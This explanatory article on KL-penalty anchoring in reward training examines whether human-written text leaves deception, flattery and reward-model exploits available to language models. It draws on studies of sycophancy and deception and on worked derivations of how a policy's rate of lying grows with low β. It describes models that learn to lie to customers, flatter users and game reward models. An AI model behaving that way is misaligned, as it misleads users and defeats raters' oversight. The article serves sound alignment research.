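# Human-written text as an anchor for language models, and the manipulation and deception it contains

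## The anchor and the argument about it

A language model, such as a chatbot, is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to everything that could come next. Developers first train it to predict an enormous collection of writing, most of it by people, and then train it further on a score that rises when it answers well. During this later training they usually keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, called the reference model or anchor, because without this limit it tends to end up writing nonsense that happens to score well. But people flatter, mislead and lie to each other in what they write, and a model that predicts their writing well has learned to do the same. It can lie in ordinary, fluent prose while staying close to the anchor. Researchers disagree about how much safety the anchor provides, and the disagreement is largely about what the anchor contains.

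### From predicting text to earning reward

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model reads a passage and predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token more probable. The same process applies to all text, so the model is trained to continue both a fraudster's letter and a chemistry textbook convincingly.

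Developers next train the model on example answers. Researchers call this supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the examples are requests with good responses. The model still learns by predicting text, but from a much smaller set that the developers chose because they want it to produce similar text. A pretrained model may well follow a question with five more questions, as in a worksheet, but after this stage it answers the question.

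In training by reward, the model writes its own answers instead of learning from examples. Each answer gets a score, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score, or reward, can come from people, from a second model that imitates people's judgements, or from the outcome of a task, such as whether code runs. Researchers call a model in this stage a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability in a given context.

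In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) at OpenAI used human preferences to train GPT-2, a model with 774 million weights. They showed hired raters the opening of a passage with four possible continuations and asked which was best. They used the choices to train a reward model, a network that predicts how highly a rater would rate a text, and then trained GPT-2 to write text that the reward model scored highly. Five thousand comparisons were enough for two tasks, writing cheerful continuations and writing vividly descriptive ones.

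A policy trained only to maximize its score does best by writing the single highest-scoring text every time. Tomek Korbak's post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* gives the example of a model that got full reward for any text containing the word "Paris". Countless sentences that mention Paris once would have earned full reward, but the model ended up repeating the word as often as it could.

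Developers therefore subtract a charge from the reward. For a prompt x and an answer y, Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy π on

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · ln [ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

where r is the reward model's score, ρ is the anchor, and β sets how heavily the charge weighs. The fraction compares the answer's probability under the policy with its probability under the anchor. If the two agree, the logarithm is zero and the policy pays nothing. If the policy has made the answer ten times as probable, the logarithm is about 2.3. The average of this logarithm over the answers that the policy writes is the Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) between policy and anchor, and its unit is the nat. So the objective is the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, and the part after the minus sign is the KL penalty.

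In one summarising task Ziegler and colleagues set β to 0.1, on a scale where the anchor's own scores had a standard deviation of 1. A tenfold rise in an answer's probability then lowered its reward by 0.23 standard deviations. In the continuation tasks they adjusted β during training to hold the divergence at 10 nats for cheerful text and 6 for descriptive text. They wanted the penalty to keep the outputs varied and to keep the policy among texts on which the reward model's scores were still meaningful. In the continuation tasks the raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the passage coherent and on topic.

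Most training on human preferences still used a KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. But he notes in a lecture, *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, that training on checkable outcomes follows different practices.

### What keeps a model near human text

Even without the penalty, the starting weights help keep a model close to where it began. The policy begins as a copy of an already trained model, and training by reward can strengthen only answers that the policy writes, which at the outset are those it already gave a fairly high probability. Lambert describes supporting work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026), which found that among the many policies that would do a new task well, training by reward tends to arrive at ones close to the starting model. They traced this effect to the model learning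 from its own outputs.

The supervised stage has a more mixed effect. It moves the model from the average of everything people write towards a selection of it. For the continuation tasks, Ziegler and colleagues trained GPT-2 first on web pages and then on BookCorpus, a collection of novels, so "close to human text" meant close to fiction. For a present-day assistant, it means close to how a helpful assistant answers requests.

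The explicit penalty ties the policy to one fixed reference model. Lambert writes that this is most often the instruction-tuned model, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from training by reward. It is usually not the raw pretrained model. The penalty therefore ties the policy to human writing only indirectly, because the reference model has usually been trained further since pretraining. If developers use an earlier reward-trained checkpoint, any bad habits it learned become part of the anchor, and the penalty does not discourage the policy from keeping them.

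### Alien and human-style exploits

An exploit is a way to score high reward without doing what the designers wanted. Some exploits are alien, meaning people would almost never write or do them. Ziegler and colleagues obtained examples by training a policy without the penalty, using a reward from a program that judged how positive a text was. Given a sentence about a woman who would always love a man, the policy continued with "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily".

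Human-style exploits are the ones people use on one another, such as lying, flattery or emotional pressure. Logan Riggs looked for what raises the scores given by a reward model with about seven billion weights. He reports in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that answers to simple factual questions scored much higher if they told the user "You're right. I'm wrong." The model had learned to reward giving in to the user, though it was a weak model trained on noisy data, and one participant in the discussion under the post doubted that ChatGPT's reward model would have the same flaws.

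Riggs could also raise the score by adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the statement that Paris is the capital of France. The words are ordinary English, but people rarely thank themselves and then reply "No problem!" Whether an exploit is alien depends on how probable it is in its context, and the penalty depends on the same probability.

The two human-style exploits that matter most here are deception and manipulation. Deception means causing someone to believe something false in order to gain something. For example, a seller who knows that a car has been in a crash tells the buyer that it hasn't, to get a better price. Manipulation means influencing someone through a weakness or a false impression rather than through reasons they would accept. The same seller might say nothing untrue but hint that only a timid person would want a mechanic to look at the car. A plain mistake is neither.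 Ziegler and colleagues found that only 6 in 30 of GPT-2's summaries were accurate before any fine-tuning, both for news articles and for Reddit posts. They called such summaries "often lies", but the model had nothing to gain by them.

### The reversed sign

An accident in the same OpenAI project showed what an anchor does when the reward is wrong. The task was to continue a passage in a cheerful tone. Raters were to choose the most positive continuation, and to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative even if its attitude was positive. Then a bug in a code change reversed the sign of the reward, so training began to favour whatever the raters would have liked least.

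Ziegler and colleagues remark that a reversed reward would usually produce incoherent text. Judging by the formula, this is because changing the sign of R as a whole turns the penalty into a bonus, so the policy gets more reward the further it moves from the anchor. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals evidently cancelled out in the penalty, because the anchor still pulled the model towards natural language while the raters' preferences stayed reversed.

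The model soon wrote nothing but sexually explicit text, no matter how innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep while it trained and only found out when the run had finished. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the company's own post about the project, gives the same account and describes the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

The anchor worked as intended throughout. It kept the text grammatical and coherent, but it did not stop the model from producing the worst of the fluent texts within reach. Novels and web pages contain plenty of explicit scenes, so the reward presumably had to change the model only a little to produce them. This is an anecdote without published measurements, and it involved no deceit, but it shows that a model can stay fluent and close to human writing while behaving as badly as the raters could describe.

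### The argument in premises, and the reply

If one puts deceit in the place of explicit fiction, the accident turns into a general argument:

1. The anchor rewards likeness to human writing, since the penalty charges little for outputs that are common in such writing.
2. Human writing includes deception and manipulation.
3. Some deception and manipulation earns reward, because whoever or whatever scores the answers can be fooled or flattered.
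4. So the anchor leaves deception and manipulation available, and training by reward can take them up at a low charge.

Hardly anyone disputes that human-written text contains deceit. Korbak, who defends the penalty, begins his post by listing dishonesty among the undesirable features of training data that models reproduce. *AI Deception* (2025), a research survey, names imitation of data as one source of deceptive incentives, alongside faulty rewards and goals that generalise badly. It adds that filtering the pretraining data is often too expensive at scale.

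Ziegler and colleagues had an early warning that raters can be fooled. Their raters preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones in 96% of comparisons for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the researchers thought the human summaries were better. The model had mostly learned to copy whole sentences, with the penalty in force throughout training. The researchers suspected that raters in a hurry rewarded copying because it is quick to check. Copying a sentence deceives nobody, but raters who rely on a shortcut like that can also reward an answer that only looks right.

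The premise about likeness is the easiest to dispute. The penalty measures distance from one particular model, most often an instruction-tuned one, which may rarely produce lies when it answers as an assistant, even if the pretraining text contains many. In that case, the penalty for a lie is large. A lie can also be available to a model without being likely. How readily training reinforces a lie depends on how often the anchor already produces it in that context (its base rate) and on how much extra reward it brings.

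*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) offers a theoretical case for seeing the human starting point as a reasonable default. It treats the anchor as a prior, a first estimate of what good text looks like, and the reward as evidence that revises it. On this view, the penalty follows from the ordinary rules for updating beliefs, and in Korbak's words KL penalties "aren't a hack". A commenter on his post disagreed, arguing that developers should work out what they actually care about and optimise that. He said staying close to the original distribution "feels like more of a hack to me".

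In *Aligning language models at Anthropic*, a page that collects his posts and comments, Korbak replied, "Maybe web text is already approximately aligned with human preferences". If so, most of the work of alignment is finished once a model has learned to predict web text, and its distribution then needs only a small adjustment. Judging outputs is also easier for the reward model, because they resemble web text. Korbak added that "you shouldn't trust your reward model blindly".

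Another commenter took the same side for a more pessimistic reason. He did not expect people ever to become good at rewarding a model for actually telling the truth, so he saw staying close to existing data as an important defence against optimising for bad feedback. The argument in premises also assumes that feedback is unreliable but reaches the opposite conclusion. Where raters cannot tell a lie from the truth, only the anchor can keep the model from lying, and it can do so only if lies are rare in it.

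There is evidence for each side. GPT-2's summaries became far more truthful as reward training moved the model away from its anchor, though largely because it copied. For Reddit posts 26 of 30 were accurate, and for news 29 of 30, compared with 6 before. In a more recent experiment, staying close to the anchor helped. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) describes training in which the reward depended on an automatic lie detector that missed about three lies in ten. With a weak penalty for moving away from the anchor, most answers were lies that the detector had missed. As the researchers strengthened the penalty by raising β, the rate of deception fell towards zero. They concluded that the penalty was "partially responsible for the model not learning to deceive". The fall also means that their anchor, the model as it was after supervised training,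 seldom deceived in that setting. By the same formula, a strong penalty would have kept the model deceptive if its anchor had often deceived there.

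## How much deception and manipulation the anchor contains

How often an anchor lies depends first on the text it learned to predict, and that text contains deceit in several forms.

### Text that deceives, depicts or explains

Scam emails, fake product reviews and some propaganda deceive their readers. A model that predicts fake reviews well can also write them, but the text contains few clues that they are fake. The reviewer doesn't mention that the seller paid him, and an honest customer might have used the same words. The model can learn the claims, the tone, and signs that often accompany fraud, such as an urgent deadline or a request for gift cards. But the text doesn't state what the writer really believed, so the model learns little about how his beliefs differed from what he wrote.

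Fiction and court transcripts depict deceivers. A novelist often tells the reader what a character knows and wants, what lie he tells and whether it works. To predict the next line well, a model has to track who knows what. So although the novelist deceives nobody, fiction is probably better material for learning deception in the full sense.

Fraud warnings, psychology textbooks and sermons explain deceit or condemn it. A model can learn from them what counts as a lie and that people disapprove of lying. It can also learn how to deceive, since a good warning about romance scams explains how they work. A developer who filtered out every page about fraud would lose the warnings along with the scams.

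### How often people lie

Psychologists have tried to count lies by asking people to record their own. For *Lying in Everyday Life* (1996), DePaulo, Kashy and colleagues had 77 college students and 70 people from the wider community record each social interaction and each lie in a diary for a week. Any deliberate attempt to mislead someone counted as a lie, however small. The students reported about two lies a day and the others about one.

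The students lied in roughly one in three interactions, and the community members in one in five. The share of lies among all their statements must have been far smaller, because an interaction normally had to last at least ten minutes to count, and people say a lot in that time. About a quarter of the lies faked a feeling more positive than the real one, as when someone told a friend that her muffins were the best ever. At most 3% faked a more negative feeling. So a good part of ordinary human lying is close to flattery. The participants didn't regard their lies as serious, though one recorded lying about a cost per square foot to make money for the company.

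People vary widely around these averages. Serota, Levine and Boster (2010), in *The Prevalence of Lying in America*, asked 1,000 American adults how many lies they had told in the past 24 hours. The average was 1.65, in line with the diaries, but 60% of respondents reported no lies, and 5.3% of respondents told half of the total. Both studies rely on participants to report their lies honestly.

A training collection samples pages rather than people, so a frequent liar's share of it depends on how much he writes. If writers resemble the survey's respondents, most seldom lie and a few tell most of the lies. In *Who Lies?*, Kashy and DePaulo (1996) found that the diary-keepers who lied more were also more manipulative and more concerned with how they came across. If such traits show in someone's writing, a model could learn to expect lies from that kind of writer.

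How often people lie also depends on the medium. In a 2004 diary study by Hancock and colleagues, cited by Serota and colleagues, students lied most often per interaction on the phone and least often by email. In the University of Oregon's *Are people lying more with social media and smartphones?*, a researcher describes repeating that study with 250 people, who again lied most in media where people respond immediately and leave no record. Web pages are written and leave a record, so rates of lying in everyday conversation may overstate the rate on web pages.

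People also lie far more in some situations than in others. Serota and colleagues cite research in which people considered deceiving only when the truth was a problem for them, and an estimate that applicants tell outright lies in 28% to 75% of job interviews.

The board game Diplomacy allows a more exact count. Players make private agreements about attacks and alliances, then reveal their moves at the same time, so anyone can break a promise. In 2020 Peskov and colleagues published twelve games in which the players had marked which of their own messages contained a lie. *Should I Trust You?* (2025), which uses this collection to train a deception detector, reports that lies about moves make up less than 1.7% of all messages.

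Lies of every kind are more common. For evaluation, the researchers drew 1,000 messages from the data they had not used for training, without selecting them further, and 80 (8%) contained lies. Experts had separately picked out 344 messages in which the same group of players negotiated over specific moves, and 59 of those (about 17%) contained lies. The samples are small, but most messages in both were honest, even though people play the game partly to deceive each other.

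However, the marks undercount deception. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024), another study of the game, notes that some top players deceive on purpose without ever writing anything untrue. A player can also promise support sincerely, then change his mind and attack. Peskov and colleagues asked only about statements that the sender knew to be false, so the figures don't cover manipulation through true statements or emotional pressure.

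### What audits of web text have counted

According to *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), 60% of the pretraining data for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020) came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, an archive that regularly copies a large part of the public web. Another web collection supplied 22%, two collections of books 8% each, and English Wikipedia 3%. The web has remained the largest source of training text since then.

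Researchers auditing this material have mostly looked for content software can recognise from the words alone. Luccioni (2021), in *What's in the Box?*, found a significant amount of hate speech and sexually explicit content in Common Crawl, even after filtering. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (2025) gives the figures as 2–6% of pages for hate speech and about 2% for sexually explicit material. It also lists misinformation among the undesirable contents of web collections, but gives no figure for it.

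None of these audits counts lies, scams or fake reviews. Lies are harder to count than slurs, because the same sentence can be a lie from one writer and an honest mistake from another, and the text rarely shows which. An auditor would have to check whether each claim was true and then work out what its writer knew.

Counts by publisher avoid this difficulty, but they measure who published the text rather than how much of it is deceptive. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched FineWeb, a large filtered collection of Common Crawl pages, for pages from news outlets that governments own, run or heavily influence. These made up only 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. But the share of them from outlets under government editorial control, rather than from independent public broadcasters such as the BBC, rose from 39% to 93%. The last jump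 in that share happened mainly because independent publishers had started to block web crawlers.

State media's share of pages differs sharply by language. State media supply 17.8% of Uyghur pages in the collection, and controlled outlets publish 58.5% of those, so about one Uyghur page in ten comes from a controlled outlet. In Chinese, state media supply only 0.2% of pages, because the Chinese web is so large. An average for the whole collection is therefore a poor guide to the text a model was trained on in a particular language. These figures count pages by publisher and don't measure how many are false, since controlled outlets also publish ordinary news such as football results.

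Such persuasive text can influence models as well as readers. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) identified Chinese state-coordinated media in open training collections and then continued a model's pretraining on it. According to Li and colleagues' summary, this made models more favourable towards the Chinese government. Detecting an intention behind the text was not necessary for the model to adopt its slant.

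Much of the new text on the web isn't written by people alone. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 5 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of the software that detects machine-written text. It estimates that in August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had generated or edited, compared with almost none before 2022. The share had recently been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year.

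Machine-written text was most common on little-connected sites such as those of small businesses, at 27.5% of pages, compared with 11.6% on the few hundred most central sites. Developers filter web pages before training on them, so the share in any training collection may differ considerably. Visokay and colleagues point out that earlier language models increasingly shape the style and norms of newer ones. If earlier assistants flatter their users, some of that flattery can reach a new model during pretraining. The anchor's text is therefore only approximately human-written.

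### Falsehood and flattery before later training

Nobody has counted the lies in pretraining text, so tests of the models themselves are more informative. An early test, TruthfulQA, consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. Lin and colleagues introduced it in the GPT-3 era and found that the larger models they tested were generally less truthful, presumably because they imitated human misconceptions better. Repeating falsehoods learned from people is not deception, however.

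Researchers have had a longer dispute over sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested for it with prompts in which a user describes his background and opinions and then asks a question with two possible answers. A model with no such tendency should choose the user's side about half the time. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), the test found that large pretrained models already agreed with the user, and that training on human feedback neither increased nor removed this tendency.

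The following year, the blogger nostalgebraist ran one of these tests, on opinions about language research, with OpenAI's models and published the results in the post *openai base models are not sycophantic at any size*. The pretrained model davinci agreed with the user 53.7% of the time, and its successor davinci-002 53.5%. With "I believe the best answer is" added to the end of the prompt, as a reader suggested, the figures were 56.7% and 52.6%. Only some of the later models, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, showed a strong tendency to agree with the user.

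A commenter suggested that Anthropic's starting model may have already been adjusted to behave like the polite and helpful assistant in a set of sample conversations. If so, the results don't conflict, because pretrained models flatter little by default and flatter more once they have learned to play an assistant.

Newer measurements partly support this. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion weights after pretraining, after supervised training on example answers, and at the end of all training. The ranges below cover the three models.

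| What the test measures | After pretraining | After supervised training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a correct answer when the user argues against it | 59–78% | 51–61% | 43–68% |
| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 71–72% | 80–92% | 92–94% |
| Affirming the user when giving personal advice | 41–53% | 75–84% | 74–87% |

The pretrained models agreed with the user's opinion much more often than OpenAI's had. The tests differed, since Yang and colleagues combined three topics and discarded unclear answers. The newer models' training data may also have included more conversations with assistants from the web. Supervised training then increased agreement with opinions and greatly increased affirmation in personal advice.

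The KL penalty usually anchors a model to its state after supervised training, and on these tests that anchor was already about as sycophantic as the final model. Training on human preferences raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. A penalty that kept these models close to their anchors would have preserved most of their sycophancy. However, the models are small, and other developers use different example answers.

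Yao and colleagues argue that a simple rate of changed answers mixes two things: how strongly a suggestion pulls on the model and how firmly the model held its answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without an added sentence such as "I think the answer is B". The model's lead, or gap, is

gap = ln p(own answer) − ln p(suggested answer)

and the push is the amount by which the added sentence reduces this gap. The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original gap. Suppose a model gives C a probability of 60% and B 15%, a gap of 1.39. If the suggestion moves these to 40% and 35%, the gap falls to 0.13. The push is then 1.26, a strong influence that a count of changed answers would miss because C is still ahead.

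With this method they tested 13 versions of models from five families and found two separate behaviours. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. Some of this is good prediction, since in human writing an expert's statement of the answer is usually right. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) describes a study of one model in which suggested answers began to have an effect early, within the first few billion tokens of pretraining.

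In conversation, however, the pretrained models mostly kept their answer when the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right". Every version with later training dropped correct answers more often than the pretrained model it came from. This seems to contradict the first row of the table, where pretrained models changed correct answers most often. But Yang and colleagues used a series of up to four rebuttals, written by another model with reasons and citations, while Yao and colleagues used a bare objection. A pretrained model may change its answer after detailed rebuttals because the text now points to another answer, even if the model has no general tendency to give in to people.

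### Tests of deceit

Deception is harder to test than flattery in a raw pretrained model, because deception requires someone who gains from it and the model has no role or goal until the prompt supplies one. Most newer tests therefore use models that already answer as assistants, which are also closer to the usual anchor.

*The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares what a model states when asked plainly with what it states under pressure to say something else, to separate lying from being wrong. Most of the models tested were dishonest more than a third of the time. Models trained with more computation knew more facts but were not reliably more honest. The tests used the leading models of early 2025 after they had finished training, so we can't tell from the results how much of the lying came from human text.

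*Machine Bullshit* (2025) comes closer to measuring a starting rate. Before the model Llama-3-8b was trained on human feedback, it asserted outright that an item had some desirable feature in 11.8% of cases where the feature was absent and in 20.9% of cases where the truth was unknown. The model was usually honest, but it made false claims often enough for training by reward to reinforce them.

How often a model deceives also depends on how the task is worded. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) compared agents instructed to deceive with agents that only had an incentive to. Models that readily followed the instruction did not necessarily lie when they had only the incentive. A test that tells a model to lie therefore measures its ability to lie, not how often it lies without being told to.

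### Models and human advisers

Language models flatter more than people do when giving personal advice, which we might not expect if their flattery came straight from human text. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) compared answers from leading assistants with human answers to the same questions. The assistants endorsed the user's actions 47% more often on average. The paper also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had voted that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but the models still endorsed their behaviour too often.

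The human advisers in this comparison were newspaper columnists and people who wrote the most popular Reddit answers. They were writing publicly to strangers, for readers who reward frankness. A friend talking in person might be much kinder, as the diary entry about muffins suggests. So the study shows that assistants flatter more than people who give advice in public, but not that they flatter more than people in general.

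In the study by Yang and colleagues, pretrained models affirmed users in 41–53% of the measurements on personal advice, compared with 75–84% after supervised training. Since pretrained models are closer to average human writing, this also suggests that assistants' heavy flattery doesn't come only from imitating how people write. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) describes a related difference between human and machine flattery. Both consist of excessive agreement and praise, and both work because people like to hear good things about themselves. But a model's flattery comes from statistical tendencies that apply to every user and topic, whereas a human flatterer usually chooses whom to please.

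### Why context changes the base rate

A model can lie rarely on average and still lie often in a particular conversation. The beginning of a text makes some kinds of document more probable as its continuation and others less so. In simplified form, the chance of a lie is

P(lie | context) = Σₖ P(k | context) · P(lie | k, context)

where k stands for each kind of document that might be under way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of documents are scams and that half of their claims are lies, against one claim in a thousand elsewhere. If all documents make equally many claims, only about 0.6% of claims are lies overall. But if the opening lines make it 80% probable that the document is a scam, the chance that the next claim is a lie rises to about 40%.

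The human data show the same kind of variation on a smaller scale. Diplomacy players lied about twice as often in negotiation as in their messages generally, and job applicants lie in many interviews even though most people report no lies on a given day. None of these studies counted lies in encyclopedias or advertisements, but the anchor's base rate is probably low in encyclopedias, because editors remove falsehoods, and much higher in advertisements, because advertisers often gain from them.

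The same assistant may work in contexts where human text is rarely deceptive and in contexts where it often is. When a user asks for the boiling point of ethanol, the answer resembles reference text, where false numbers are unusual. When a shop instructs the same model to sell a mediocre phone, the closest human text is advertising, where exaggerated claims about the battery are common.

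## What the penalty charges for a lie and for gibberish

If training finds the best policy the objective allows, a short formula gives that policy's rate of lying from the anchor's rate of lying, the extra reward for a lie, and β.

### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, with π for the policy, ρ for the anchor and r for the reward as before, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) · [ r(y) − β · ln( π(y) / ρ(y) ) ]

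where the sum runs over all possible answers y. Korbak and colleagues give the policy that makes J as large as possible:

π*(y) = ρ(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the result, solve this formula for the reward, which gives r(y) = β · ln( π*(y) / ρ(y) ) + β · ln Z, and put that into J. The anchor's probabilities cancel, which leaves

J(π) = β · ln Z − β · KL(π, π*)

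The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the other term is never negative, and it is zero only when π and π* are identical. So J is largest when π equals π*.

To get the best policy, we therefore multiply each of the anchor's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with reward, then rescale them so they sum to 1. Korbak and colleagues illustrate the case β = 1 with a reward equal to the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. The best policy then writes what the anchor would write, given that the text is inoffensive.

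The same reading applies when the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a rater approves of an answer. Suppose raters approve of a lie 90% of the time and of the honest answer 45% of the time. At β = 1, the lie's probability relative to the honest answer doubles. At β = 0.1, it increases by a factor of 2 to the tenth power, or 1,024, as if ten independent raters, each with these same approval rates, all had to approve of every answer.

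Dividing the formula for one answer, A, by the formula for another, B, removes Z:

π*(A) / π*(B) = [ ρ(A) / ρ(B) ] · exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

Training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(reward advantage / β), so if the two rewards are equal, the odds stay as they were in the anchor. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, point this out for correct solutions to a problem, but it also holds for lies. Training changes how often the policy lies, but if two lies earn the same reward and the anchor produces one ten times as often as the other, so does the best policy.

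The odds formula also applies to whole classes of answers, such as all lies against all honest answers, as long as every answer within a class gets the same reward. If rewards differ within a class, the answers with the highest rewards count for more, and when β is small, a few lies with very high rewards can account for nearly all the lying.

### A lie with a base rate of 1%

Suppose a customer asks whether a phone's battery lasts two days, and it doesn't. The anchor falsely answers yes 1% of the time, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 99. The lie earns 1 point more reward than the truth because customers like to hear yes.

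At β = 0.5, training multiplies the odds of a lie by exp(2), about 7.4. The odds become 7.4 to 99, so the policy lies about 7% of the time. At β = 0.1, with the same anchor, lie and reward, the factor is exp(10), about 22,000, and the policy lies about 99.6% of the time.

If 1% of the anchor's outputs are lies, a policy that always lies, but keeps the anchor's mix of lies, makes each lie 100 times as probable. Its KL divergence from the anchor is therefore ln(100), or about 4.6 nats. In general, a policy that always produces a behaviour with base rate p, and otherwise matches the anchor, has a divergence of ln(1/p) nats. OpenAI's 2022 post *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same rule for any policy that samples from the original model and keeps only outputs of a chosen kind.

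The penalty multiplies this amount by β. At β = 0.5, constant lying loses 2.3 points of reward to the penalty and gains only 0.99, since the anchor already lied 1% of the time. At β = 0.1, it loses 0.46 points for the same gain. The policy lies exactly half the time when 1/β equals ln(99), or β is about 0.22.

The table gives the best policy's rate of lying for other base rates, with the reward advantage kept at 1.

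| Base rate of the lie | Cost of certainty (nats) | Rate at β = 0.5 | Rate at β = 0.2 | Rate at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.7% | 13% | 96% |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 1 in 10 | 2.3 | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |

In the middle of this table, the result of training depends heavily on context. With β at 0.2, a lie that occurs one time in 10,000 in reference text stays rare after training. In a sales pitch, where the anchor might produce the same lie one time in ten, it becomes the normal answer. Before training on human feedback, Llama-3-8b claimed that a missing feature existed in 11.8% of cases, which is close to the bottom row.

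Only the ratio of the reward advantage to β enters the formula, so the effect of a given β depends on the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. At the β of 0.1 that Ziegler and colleagues used for summarising, a lie that raised the score by one standard deviation would have risen from a base rate of 1% to 99.6% if training had reached the optimal policy. Developers can also reduce the advantage itself. If raters catch the lie more often and its average advantage drops to half a standard deviation, the rate at β = 0.1 falls to 60%, the same as if β had doubled.

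Ziegler and colleagues allowed 10 nats of divergence for cheerful continuations, which is enough to make a model always show any behaviour that the anchor shows at least once in 22,000 passages. A lie at 4.6 nats is well within that allowance. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarising, training by reward could typically reach about 10 nats before results on the true objective started to get worse.

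### A meaningless string

Now suppose that a flaw in the reward model gives a meaningless string of 50 tokens 5 points more than an honest answer. The anchor gives each successive token a probability of e^-8, about one in 3,000, so the whole string has a probability of e^-400. The penalty for always producing the string is therefore 400 nats, 87 times the penalty for the lie.

At β = 0.1, the reward advantage of 5 multiplies the string's odds relative to the honest answer by e^50. This raises them from e^-400 to only e^-350, so the string remains practically impossible. At β = 0.01, the factor is e^500, and the odds become e^100 to 1 in the string's favor. Always producing the string would gain 5 points of reward, and the penalty would be 40 points at β = 0.1 and 4 at β = 0.01.

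If the same reward model scores both the lie and the string above an honest answer, the best policy is mostly honest when β is above about 0.22. It mostly lies when β is between about 0.22 and about 0.0101, and mostly produces the string when β is lower still. The string's reward advantage is five times the lie's, but the policy prefers the lie over a more than twentyfold range of β because the lie gains about 0.2 points per nat and the string only 0.0125.

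This example often somewhat overstates the penalty for gibberish. Many strings may exploit the same flaw, in which case the penalty depends on their total probability, but even a million equally improbable strings would lower it only from 400 nats to 386. Repetition makes a bigger difference. Once a text has repeated a word several times, a language model usually gives further repeats a high probability, so later words in a run of "easily easily easily" add less to the penalty. The reward advantage may also be far larger than 5. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* shows that if enormous scoring errors are common enough, policies can earn very high reward under the penalty while being no more useful than the anchor.

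### Rare answers, harmful or not

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that the policy is penalized for "increasing the probability of responses that the reference policy considered unlikely". The formula has no term for harm, so a false claim about a battery and a false claim about the safe dose of a medicine receive the same penalty if the anchor produces them equally often.

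The penalty applies equally to useful answers. Suppose 1% of the anchor's answers include frank advice that a cheaper phone would suit the customer better, and raters give these answers 1 extra point. At β = 0.5, the best policy gives this advice about 7% of the time, the same rate as for the lie. A developer who raises β to suppress rare lies therefore suppresses rare good answers too, and lowering β makes both more common. The formula doesn't determine whether to raise or lower β, and Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives limited guidance on such settings.

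The anchor gives some protection against lies, though much less than against gibberish, as their penalties of 4.6 and 400 nats suggest. At β = 0.5, the best policy tells a lie with a real advantage in reward 7% of the time, whereas without the penalty it would tell it every time. The protection weakens as lies become more common in the anchor or earn more reward, until it is slight.

The protection also disappears as β shrinks. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that mark an answer simply as valid or invalid, and finds that when β is small enough, any advantage in the rate of valid answers outweighs closeness to the original model. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains that as β approaches zero, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring answers among those to which the anchor assigns any probability. That condition excludes almost nothing, because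 a language model normally gives every string some probability, however tiny. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* finds that under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the policy that training aims for concentrates on few answers. Even a training algorithm that works perfectly would then produce a narrow range of outputs.

Training rarely runs to completion, as Nicolicioiu and colleagues note, so it seldom reaches the best policy. Stopping early helps more against gibberish than against lies, because training can reinforce only answers that the policy writes. A lie with a probability of 1% turns up about once in 100 answers, so training finds it almost at once. A string with probability e^-400 never turns up by chance, and training could reach it only gradually, by first reinforcing less strange texts that already score a little better.

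### Picking from the best fraction

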